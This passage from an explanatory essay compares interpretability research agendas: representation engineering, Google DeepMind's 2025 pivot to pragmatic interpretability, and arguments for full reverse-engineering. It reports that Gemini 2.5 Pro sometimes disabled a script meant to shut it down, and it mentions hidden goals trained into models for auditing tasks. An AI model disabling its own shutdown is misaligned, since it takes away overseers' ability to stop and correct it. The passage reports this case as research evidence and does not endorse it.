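Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, an approach called representation engineering. The direction that Anthropic subtracted in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one such pattern. Researchers can use this approach to control a behaviour without explaining how neurons produce it, but the lack of an explanation makes it harder to know what else the intervention changes.

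In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the assumption that a network's reasoning consists of processes a person could understand. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. The modular addition network is a clear example of this, but the failed attempt to explain how Pythia-2.8B looks up athletes' sports suggests that the assumption may not hold for every task.

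Hendrycks and Hiscott think the practical returns of interpretability have been roughly nonexistent. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disagrees, noting that the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that help continue repeated text, led to better versions of an alternative to the transformer. This shows that studying mechanisms can help people build models, but it is weaker evidence that researchers can fully explain existing ones.

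### Useful results or full understanding?

Google DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in 2025. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) presented the change as a move towards work that researchers can test on current models. One of the team's reasons is self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one and make the ablation hard to interpret. Another is that the errors of sparse features show no sign of disappearing. Models also increasingly work over many steps and use outside tools, so a full explanation would have to cover more.

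The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, such as uncovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. It also recommends trying simple methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. After the team added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This required no analysis of neurons, but it depended on written reasoning that pointed to the cause, and a model that adds two numbers in a single forward pass produces no such reasoning.

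The team still calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several". *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by an OpenAI researcher who worked on sparse transformers, argues for that bet. It compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once, while printing a few values gives only scattered clues. A fix that works for unknown reasons may also stop working without warning in a later model.

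The post acknowledges that current methods fall far short, and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures its writer can devise. But it reports progress on weaker measures. The circuit for choosing between two names in GPT-2 small contained more than two dozen whole attention heads, while OpenAI's sparse transformers need about half a dozen attention channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. The comparison somewhat favours the newer work, because OpenAI trained those models to have simple circuits.

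One reader replied that a perfect answer to a question about a model would require showing that no hidden structure in the model invalidates it. The reader thought this was unattainable, and that self-repair and attention heads that oppose the right answer made even approximate arguments difficult. This is again the problem of showing that something is absent, and smaller circuits solve it only if the researcher can also account for everything outside them.

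The pragmatic approach has critics too. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging interpretability by its practical results rewards whatever beats simpler methods, whether or not it improves understanding. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post doubted that Newton and Darwin could have planned their discoveries around specific uses. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to continue it, but expects too many to choose it because they enjoy it. The arithmetic results don't settle this disagreement. The error detector used earlier findings about circles, but it worked without a complete account of addition.

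Attempts at full explanations continued in 2026, including work by Bushnaq and colleagues on splitting weights into simple pieces and the Alignment Research Center's study of tiny networks. Another reader of the ambitious post, a mathematician, asked whether every relevant input might have an explanation that works only for similar inputs, with no single explanation for all of them. A bag of heuristics could be like this. Researchers might then explain every answer they examined and still be unable to predict what the model would do on inputs unlike those they had studied.
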